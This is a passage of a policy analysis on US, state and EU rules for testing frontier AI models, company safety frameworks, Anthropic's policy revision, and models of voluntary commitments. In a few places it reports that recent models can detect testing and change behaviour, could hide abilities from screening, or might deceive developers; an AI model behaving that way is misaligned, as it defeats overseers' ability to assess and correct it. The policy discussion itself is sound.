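The threat of regulation, the basis of *F*, is a plausible reason for the May agreements. According to SecureWorld, CAISI announced them one day after the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review. However, companies and officials are unlikely to have negotiated terms for classified testing in a day, so the article probably didn't prompt the agreements. The companies may have heard about the possible review earlier through their contacts.

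The plan for a compulsory review and the voluntary agreements may also have a common cause. According to the reports, officials were considering the review because of Anthropic's Mythos model. If Mythos alarmed the government and the other developers at about the same time, it could have led to both. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed their agreements before these reports, although they may have been responding to earlier proposals for regulation.

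In June the government publicly ruled out using the order to create a licensing system, which should have weakened the threat of compulsion. If that threat was developers' main motive for cooperating, they should then have handed over models more slowly or handed over less. CAISI could check this in its own records, but it would be hard to isolate the order's effect because the Anthropic suspension came ten days after the order and the first of the new testing bills came in July.

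The hope of preventing a stricter law can persist after a first law passes. This motive may be stronger for frontier developers than for firms in most industries, because there are few of them and Congress has many tougher proposals available. A developer that caused trouble under a mild law could expect calls for licensing or a ban. However, *F* is smaller for a developer that would welcome a law. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that because two of its models were suspended in June.

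### Signals and information under a mandate

The leading developers would lose little of *S*, since five of them already have agreements and outsiders see little of what the agreements involve. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, and the participants in the August framework are not public either. A smaller company that could have used an agreement to win government contracts might lose more.

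The effect on *I*, the information developers receive, is harder to predict. Warner's bill would require NSA to give developers guidance, which no law now requires of CAISI. It would also let operators of critical infrastructure try a model on their own systems in a secure facility before its release. A developer could then learn how its model behaves in a power company's network, for example, which it could hardly test by itself.

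The American AI Security Act would turn much of this advice into conditions for release. A developer may value advice less when it has to follow it, especially if the testers misunderstand its product. It could challenge a mistaken finding, but doing so could delay the release. The Congressional Research Service notes that even voluntary reviews may expose companies to more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. A developer worried about this might want to share as little as possible, and a duty to hand over the weights would add to that worry.

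The added cost of joining (*C*) should fall once a developer has staff with security clearances and a safe way to send its weights to NSA. But the same few specialists would probably deal with both agencies. If they spent every week before a release answering NSA's questions, they would have no time for CAISI or UK AISI. Neither American bill would require developers to give UK AISI access, so British officials could lose access because of an American mandate even if every developer still wanted to help.

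### Staff as the limit

Government testers would also be short of time. Suppose an agency has 50 testers who each work 46 weeks a year, or 2,300 staff-weeks, and a thorough evaluation takes 50 staff-weeks. The agency can do 46 a year. If a mandate covers eight developers, each with twelve releases or substantial modifications a year, the same staff must review 96 models and can spend only about 24 staff-weeks on each.

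These numbers are invented, but a blanket mandate on AI testing could have the same weakness as one on container scanning. The agency would have to divert time from the most worrying models to minor updates. A narrow definition of covered models would help, as would more money. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the June order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear what resources there are for technical work such as benchmarking.

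The American AI Security Act allows release if the government misses its deadline, so a lack of testers would not block a model forever. But the law could then delay a release by up to 60 days without anyone finishing the tests. The agency could instead let the deadline pass for minor updates and concentrate on the rest. This would bring back some risk-based inspection, although the developers of those updates would wait for no benefit.

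Both bills assign mandatory testing to NSA, whereas the developers' voluntary agreements are with CAISI. SecureWorld noted in May that nobody had defined how voluntary and compulsory reviews would work together. If CAISI's testers moved to NSA, the number of voluntary evaluations would fall even if developers were as willing as before to take part. A critic could mistake that fall for evidence that the mandate had crowded out voluntary testing.

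### The case for compulsion and the case against

In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." It asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models and for more examination before they are used inside or outside companies. The letter doesn't give an example of a developer refusing to let officials test a model, but the argument holds without one, because a developer could stop cooperating when it has something to hide, which is when officials would most want access. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part in the June framework or if the reviews are too short.

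Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, makes the narrower argument that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is fairly convincing for tests that depend on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work, but less so for risks such as a model deceiving its developer, where the NSA has no obvious advantage over an outside research group.

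Opponents worry about delay and trade secrets as well as cooperation. When two House members published a draft bill with compulsory audits in June, the trade association NetChoice objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. NetChoice's spokesman said these could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and the job of developing voluntary standards, so one law could both impose duties and make the voluntary programme more secure.

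Whether a review delays a release depends on what else the developer is doing. If the developer's own final tests take six weeks, a 30-day review can run at the same time without delaying the release. If the model is ready to sell, the company loses a month of extra income from it, and users wait a month for its benefits. Industry's objection to delay is stronger when a developer makes a series of substantial modifications, each with its own review, than when it makes one major release a year.

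One worry is that a formal minimum could crowd out voluntary cooperation. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that reviews must not become a bottleneck or "a checkbox exercise". A developer's lawyers could treat the 21 days in Warner's bill as all the government is entitled to, and engineers could stop offering anything extra. This seems more likely at companies that joined voluntary arrangements reluctantly. But a mandate matters most for developers that now offer nothing, and for them even a formal test would be an improvement.

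No federal law yet requires developers to submit models for government testing, so nobody has been able to observe whether such a law would crowd out voluntary testing. The bills might already have changed what developers hand over, because companies can react to a law before it passes. Outsiders cannot check this, since neither the government nor the developers publish what access testers get to each model. Arguments on both sides therefore rely on reasoning and on evidence from other industries.

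### Congress in December 2026

By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and a large House majority, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster, and at least eleven to override a veto. Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law.

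Several proposals rely on private auditors more than on government testers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is revising it and may go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. If Congress required only private audits, developers could still choose whether to let CAISI test their models, and some might decide that paying an auditor was enough.

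Other lawmakers want the government to be more involved. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which could help his proposal for NSA access. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

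## Company safety frameworks once the law refers to them

While Congress debates who should test AI models, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The laws don't require any particular test. The European Union has a similar arrangement with much larger fines. Developers had published frameworks voluntarily since Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023, so these laws turn an existing practice into a duty. Developers that break their own frameworks now risk a fine as well as embarrassment, and they can reduce that risk by promising less.

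### What each regime requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains both the state's framework duty and its incident-reporting duty. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework on ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

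The law sets few requirements for how good the framework must be. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it could apparently comply while setting a very high danger threshold or using very little outside evaluation. But it has to follow whatever it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so a developer that sincerely made a promise and then failed to keep it could still owe a penalty.

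The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of this text but is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator also gets broad rulemaking power, which it might use to discourage vague frameworks.

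Both states reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Late amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

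The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, although they choose the criteria.

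| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Must the developer hold back a model that is too dangerous? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, by its own criteria |
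| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What an ambitious promise costs

Suppose a developer is considering a promise that outside experts will test every major model for at least four weeks before release. It expects the promise to bring in $2 million a year from customers who care about safety. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that it will break the promise, perhaps because a competitor launches early and it doesn't want to wait. If it breaks the promise, there is a 50 percent chance that officials find out and win a penalty. If courts always impose the maximum penalty, the expected penalty each year is a tenth of that maximum.

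| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty per year | What remains of the $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York) | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | $300,000 | $1.7 million |
| $10 million (earlier versions of both laws) | $1 million | $1 million |
| $30 million (earlier version in New York, later violations) | $3 million | –$1 million |
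| $600 million (3 percent of a $20 billion turnover) | $60 million | –$58 million |

With these numbers, the developer makes the promise as long as the maximum penalty is below $20 million. The state penalties as enacted should discourage only promises that bring in very little. A developer's lawyers might be more cautious, because a court could count each model released in breach as a separate violation, and a lawsuit costs money even if the developer wins. The EU's maximum penalty could discourage almost any promise, though regulators would be unlikely to impose it for one shortened test.

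The developer could also word the promise so that it is hard to break. For example, a promise to involve outside experts "where appropriate" seems to satisfy SB 53 but commits the developer to almost nothing. Counting promises before and after a law would miss this kind of crowding out, because the framework would still cover every topic.

The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect on what companies say elsewhere. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is safer. The good-faith exception weakens this argument, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But the law doesn't require executives to speak frankly in interviews,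 and a cautious lawyer would discourage them from doing so.

### Why a penalty can also encourage promises

In the example, customers paid the same for the promise whether or not anyone could enforce it. Suppose instead that they would pay $4 million for a promise certain to be kept, but only $2 million for a voluntary one, because they think companies keep half of those. If a legal penalty raises their confidence to 75 percent, they pay $3 million. The developer gains $1 million in extra business and loses $100,000 in expected penalties, so the law makes the promise more attractive to the developer.

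Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53. It said one of the law's merits was public accountability for the commitments in developers' frameworks, backed by monetary penalties. It also said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

However, a small penalty may do little for customers' confidence. If keeping a promise means a product delay that costs $50 million, a $1 million fine won't change the developer's mind, and informed customers will know that. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company its framework duty covers. But a penalty large enough to make an expensive promise credible is also large enough to deter a company from making it.

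Companies can also change a promise, which is cheaper than breaking it. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from weakening its framework, and the public might not see the new version for 30 days. An ambitious promise is therefore less risky to make, since the developer can withdraw it if it becomes too expensive, but it is also less useful to anyone relying on it.

Supporters of a legal minimum also argue that it stops competitors from undercutting careful developers. SB 53 does this for publication, since a competitor can no longer save money by having no framework or gain an advantage by hiding its risk assessments entirely. But a developer that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready can still lose customers to a competitor whose framework allows an earlier release. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to judge a model's risks acceptable before they proceed, but a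 competitor can still choose laxer criteria.

### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the law. It said that its original policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), would remain voluntary and would describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

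Separating the compliance framework from the RSP could protect ambitious promises. If only the compliance framework counts as the "framework" that the law penalises a developer for breaking, Anthropic can limit it to what it is sure to achieve and keep its more ambitious plans in the RSP. The law then need not crowd out the ambitious promises, but it doesn't make them more credible either.

A court might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that description. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would help the company's case. It explains that the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and that separate documents deal with statutory definitions. Anthropic says it keeps them separate so that the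 RSP can focus on the most important measures. Avoiding liability would be another sensible reason, but Anthropic does not mention it. Whatever a court decided about the framework duty, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what Anthropic says in the RSP about managing risks the law covers.

### The end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the RSP with a third version that dropped its best-known promise. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build them in time. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection,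 but many readers still took the promise as binding.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves security against theft of model weights by hostile states from the first group to the second. The company kept its existing safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a safety roadmap whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

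On its face, this looks like what the incentive argument predicts. A law begins to penalise broken promises, and within two months a leading developer replaces a promise with goals. But the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave were different:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high.
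- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The RSP itself emphasises competition. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

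The absence of liability from this list proves little, because a company has little reason to announce that its lawyers advised it to promise less. The timing is better evidence of whether liability drove the revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year, which means he started around seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Someone at Anthropic could have expected such a law by then, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. But avoiding a penalty of at most $1 million per violation seems a weak motive compared with avoiding a halt in development that might last years.

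Under the old promise, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky says he therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. This pressure existed even though nobody outside the company was threatening a fine. A large legal penalty for breaking a framework could add to it in any company that has to decide for itself whether a threshold applies.

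In the same account, Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with weapons if the RSP had not made stronger protection a public goal. He thinks much of the pressure to meet that goal came from everyone in the company knowing about it and from the embarrassment of missing it. If he is right, weakening such voluntary promises can reduce real safety work, even if no law enforced them.

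One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticized the revision, arguing that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him the RSP was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it change the promise openly rather than silently break it later.

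SB 53 can help make developers more open about their safety commitments, but not more likely to keep them. Anthropic had said that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments quietly. It later abandoned one publicly and explained why. But the document it changed was the one it regards as voluntary, so the law may not have required it to announce or explain the change.

### Who signed the EU code

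Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the whole EU code in the summer of 2025, although the AI Act's penalties are far larger than those in either American state. If they had mainly feared enforceable promises, more of them would probably have stayed out. However, a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. The Commission also warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information, so signing brought a form of inspection relief.

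Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The first complaint is close to the incentive argument, since a company that can't tell what a promise will require has good reason not to make it. The second is more about how many duties the code contains than whether they can be enforced, so Meta might have objected to the same duties even if the underlying law carried no penalties.

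xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and criticised the code's other parts as harmful to innovation, especially the one on copyright. This is awkward for the theory that companies mainly fear promises about catastrophic risk, because xAI accepted that chapter and rejected the rest. Google signed everything but warned that the code and the Act could slow Europe's development of AI.

The code may also limit the freedom Anthropic gained by dropping its pause pledge. As a signatory, the company must still judge a model's risks acceptable before proceeding, and its criteria can take competitors' behaviour into account only as far as the AI Office allows. If the office enforces the code strictly, a duty under it could partly replace the voluntary pledge, which would be substitution rather than crowding out.

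### Whether companies kept their voluntary promises

How much a law can damage voluntary commitments depends on how well companies were keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023. On average, the companies earned a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with more than 80 percent. Most companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights.

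These scores depend on what companies disclosed, so the study can't distinguish broken promises from undisclosed work. A developer might protect its weights well but say little about it, partly because a detailed description could help thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check has limited value as a public commitment, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly add disclosure.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more later made the same promise. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the 20 had not published one that they counted. The legislatures of both states cited this kind of unevenness as a reason for their laws, noting that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice but that not all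 developers provided enough consistent information.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement and don't measure compliance. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still learn too little about the danger, whether or not there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

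### Separating the law from competition and progress

Other developers had made their promises depend on competitors before SB 53 passed. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other companies took similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's revision a year later went further in the same direction. Competition explains this sequence better than SB 53 does, because the first two frameworks came before the law.

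Faster progress in AI made earlier safety commitments harder to keep. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, its strictest requirements applied to models that seemed several generations away, so committing to them was easy. By 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years, according to Karnofsky, who saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause. A commitment can last for years because the developer hasn't yet had to act on it. If the developer weakens it when that time comes, and a law happens to have arrived shortly before, observers could easily blame the law.

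A lack of regulation may have contributed too. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require similar safeguards from everyone, and it cited their slow progress as one reason for the revision. This fits Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, in which firms offer less when the threat of legislation is weaker. Karnofsky gives this reason less weight because he thinks the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and because he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

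Legislation more visibly affects where companies put their promises. The new RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, which the old version listed only as under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. But Anthropic's compliance framework covers all three, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic may have moved these risks to the document where the law requires them. A researcher who read only the voluntary policy could mistake such a move for reduced effort.

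Some of the gains may also be smaller than they look. Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports contain broadly the same kind of information that SB 53 and the EU code already require companies to give officials. The clearest voluntary addition is publication. Anthropic publishes the reports, whereas the summaries it sends to California about the risks of internal use are confidential.

SB 53 should gradually make such comparisons easier, because large developers must now publish a justification whenever they materially change their binding framework. Developers are unlikely to cite fear of penalties, but researchers can check whether "will" has become "may" or a deadline has disappeared. Researchers could also compare Anthropic's binding framework with its voluntary policy on the risks that both cover. If the binding framework were consistently vaguer, that would be fairly direct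 evidence that the penalty discourages firm promises.

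## Mandates designed to keep voluntary cooperation

A legislature can write a testing law so that firms still gain by doing more than the minimum. The TSA did this for air cargo by letting certified companies screen their own shipments. The table compares five designs that could give AI developers a similar incentive.

| Design | What the developer puts in | What it gains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
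| Compulsory minimum, with faster review for those that do more | Early versions, models without safeguards, engineers' help | An earlier release | Officials reward access that looks generous but tells them little |
| Testing by certified private bodies | Fees and confidential material | A choice of tester | Testers go easy on clients that pay them |
| Safe harbour for voluntary disclosure | Prompt reports of its own failures | Lower penalties or none | Developers confess only to small things |
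| Mandate triggered by measured risk | A short screening test | No further review if the model scores low | Developers avoid finding danger |
| Duty that applies only if the developer refuses access | Access on agreed terms | Freedom from a stricter procedure | Slow or partial access is hard to call a refusal |

### One developer under three regimes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses $400,000 for each day a review delays a new model. Meeting a legal minimum would cost it $2 million in staff time. Deeper cooperation would cost $5 million in all, but the testers' findings would be worth $2 million to the developer. Without a mandate, cooperating would be worth another $4 million because it would make a law less likely.

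A blanket mandate requires a 30-day review for every model. The other mandate in the table cuts the review to 15 days for developers that cooperate more deeply.

| | Result of doing the minimum | Result of deeper cooperation | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate (the minimum is nothing) | $0 | +$1 million | Cooperate |
| Blanket mandate | –$14 million | –$15 million | Minimum |
| Mandate with faster review | –$14 million | –$9 million | Cooperate |

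The blanket mandate crowds out the deeper cooperation, but only by a margin of $1 million. Shortening the review by three days would save the developer $1.2 million, enough to restore its reason to cooperate, so the legislature could offer a reduction of much less than 15 days. A smaller reduction also leaves testers more time. They would find as much in 15 days as in 30 only if the developer's help let them work twice as fast.

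Other developers would choose differently. One that loses only $50,000 a day would save $750,000 from the 15 days, which is too little to change its decision. A developer that doesn't expect its cooperation to prevent a law would lose $3 million by cooperating without a mandate, so it would give officials nothing. The blanket mandate makes that developer do the minimum without crowding out any voluntary cooperation.

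Even with the faster review, the cooperative developer is $10 million worse off than with no mandate. Its cooperation would show that the reward works, but not that the mandate is worth its cost.

### Certified private testers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring private audits. Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. The audits could therefore affect how developers work everywhere.

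The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the final vote, lets the auditor see whatever it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site without taking copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

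The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework section, which largely means whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. Audits also raise the chance that a broken promise is detected. In the earlier example of a promise worth $2 million a year, raising that chance from 50 to 90 percent would raise the expected penalty from $100,000 to $180,000, using Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation. That increase seems too small to discourage many promises.

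California has taken the opposite approach by setting standards for auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that might have shielded them from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The legislature therefore removed much of the reward for volunteering, although a developer can still show the audit to a court. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

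The Illinois and California laws could complement each other. A developer that needs an audit for Illinois could choose an auditor that California has approved, and use the same report to reassure customers and courts. But California's criteria may not be ready until the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so the first auditors may have no official approval.

How testers are paid also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A regulator can invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding how careful to be.

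Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Companies behave well under a good regulator, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators stop investing, and companies go back to taking risks. If the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from those that missed something, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a bad one earns nothing. Regulators then have a reason to invest even when they rarely catch anyone.

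Under the Illinois law, developers pay their own auditors, so the government has no payment to take back. A state could get a similar effect by withdrawing an auditor's approval after a serious lapse, and SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for this. But someone in government must be able to discover what the auditor missed, which would be difficult for a state that relied on private testers because it had none of its own.

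*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing whole companies, including how they use models internally and protect them from theft. It also calls for a non-profit body to oversee the auditors and rules to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. The paper defines four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It recommends the next level, at which auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

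The paper also proposes making audits a condition of some government contracts, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for them even without a general mandate. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal, though they also know better than most people what auditors can currently do.

Unlike an auditor, an insurer pays if the developer causes harm, which gives it a reason to test carefully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests a narrow mandate that would require insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer rather than one the developer owns. However, an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers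 or encouraged superficial compliance.

### Disclosure, risk triggers and powers held in reserve

A safe harbour spares developers the penalty for violations they disclose, so it is worth no more to them than the penalty they would otherwise expect. If officials would discover half of all violations and fine each one $1 million, the protection is worth $500,000 to a developer that has broken the rules. The developer won't disclose a failure if it would lose more than $500,000 in business by doing so. With a $30 million fine, the protection would be worth $15 million. A safe harbour may therefore need a mandate with fairly severe penalties to encourage disclosure.

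Developers could still use the protection mainly to report trivial failures, as companies did under EPA's Audit Policy. The legislature could exclude serious harm from the protection, as aviation regulators exclude accidents, but compulsory reporting rules would then have to cover the worst events. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, if auditors follow established best practice. These would protect the people looking for problems without excusing the developer that caused them.

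The frontier AI laws in Illinois and California apply above certain levels of computing power and revenue. Both are easier to measure than danger, but a smaller model can be more dangerous than a large one. A trigger based on test results would identify dangerous models more accurately, but a developer that runs the tests itself would gain by running them badly. Suppose a full review would cost the developer $20 million, and a thorough test has a 30 percent chance of triggering it, compared with 10 percent for a superficial test. The thorough test then adds $4 million to the developer's expected review costs.

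Officials could avoid this problem by screening every model themselves, as CBP does when it checks every container for radiation. The agency in the earlier example, with 2,300 staff-weeks for 96 models, could spend five staff-weeks screening each one and still do 36 full evaluations of 50 staff-weeks each. That would be better than a shallow review of all 96 if the screening picked out the right 36. But a model that can detect testing and hide its abilities might get through the screening.

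A duty that applies only to developers that refuse access would strengthen the government's bargaining position. The firm in the earlier example based on Segerson and Miceli's model would offer up to 6 staff-months of voluntary testing to avoid a 40 percent chance of a law. If refusing made the same duty certain, the firm would offer up to 15. A developer also couldn't rely on its competitors' cooperation to prevent the duty, because its own refusal would trigger it.

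However, a developer seldom needs to refuse outright. It could send its model two weeks late, or provide only the public version, and call that cooperation. To prevent this, the law would have to specify which version officials get, how long before release, and what help the developer must provide. The more precise these terms are, the more the law resembles an ordinary minimum requirement. The agency would also have to keep testers and secure facilities ready for cases that might never arise.

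Two voluntary arrangements from September 2026 could provide the access that keeps such a duty from applying. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and work inside the company. OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and external auditors, the Associated Press reported.

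The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A legislature could exempt developers from mandatory testing as long as they give independent evaluators good access, and require it of any developer that sends them away. Evaluators inside a company might also notice a dangerous internal model that a pre-release review would miss.

### What the formal models predict

Some theorists argue that binding promises can work better than a rule for everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. A careful developer pays for precautions and works at normal speed. A careless one works faster but risks losing everything it has gained in a disaster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they tie.

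The table shows what happens if carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is so large that other costs hardly matter.

| Chance of disaster if careless | Better for the two developers together | What they tend to do without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Speed |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Two careless developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so carelessness benefits the pair unless disasters destroy more than a third of their winnings. Each developer individually has a stronger reason to be careless, because a careless developer beats a careful one and takes the whole prize instead of half. Both therefore stay careless at risks of up to 78 percent.

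A regulator that punishes all carelessness can help when the risk is moderate, but may make developers too cautious when it is low. Han and colleagues instead model two developers who can promise each other to be careful. The promise binds only if both sign, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A developer that never signs is free to take risks.

In simulations of this arrangement, developers mostly race without signing when the risk is low. They mostly sign and keep their promises when the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, and they are careful without signing when it is higher. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing, though some cheats survive when punishment is weak.

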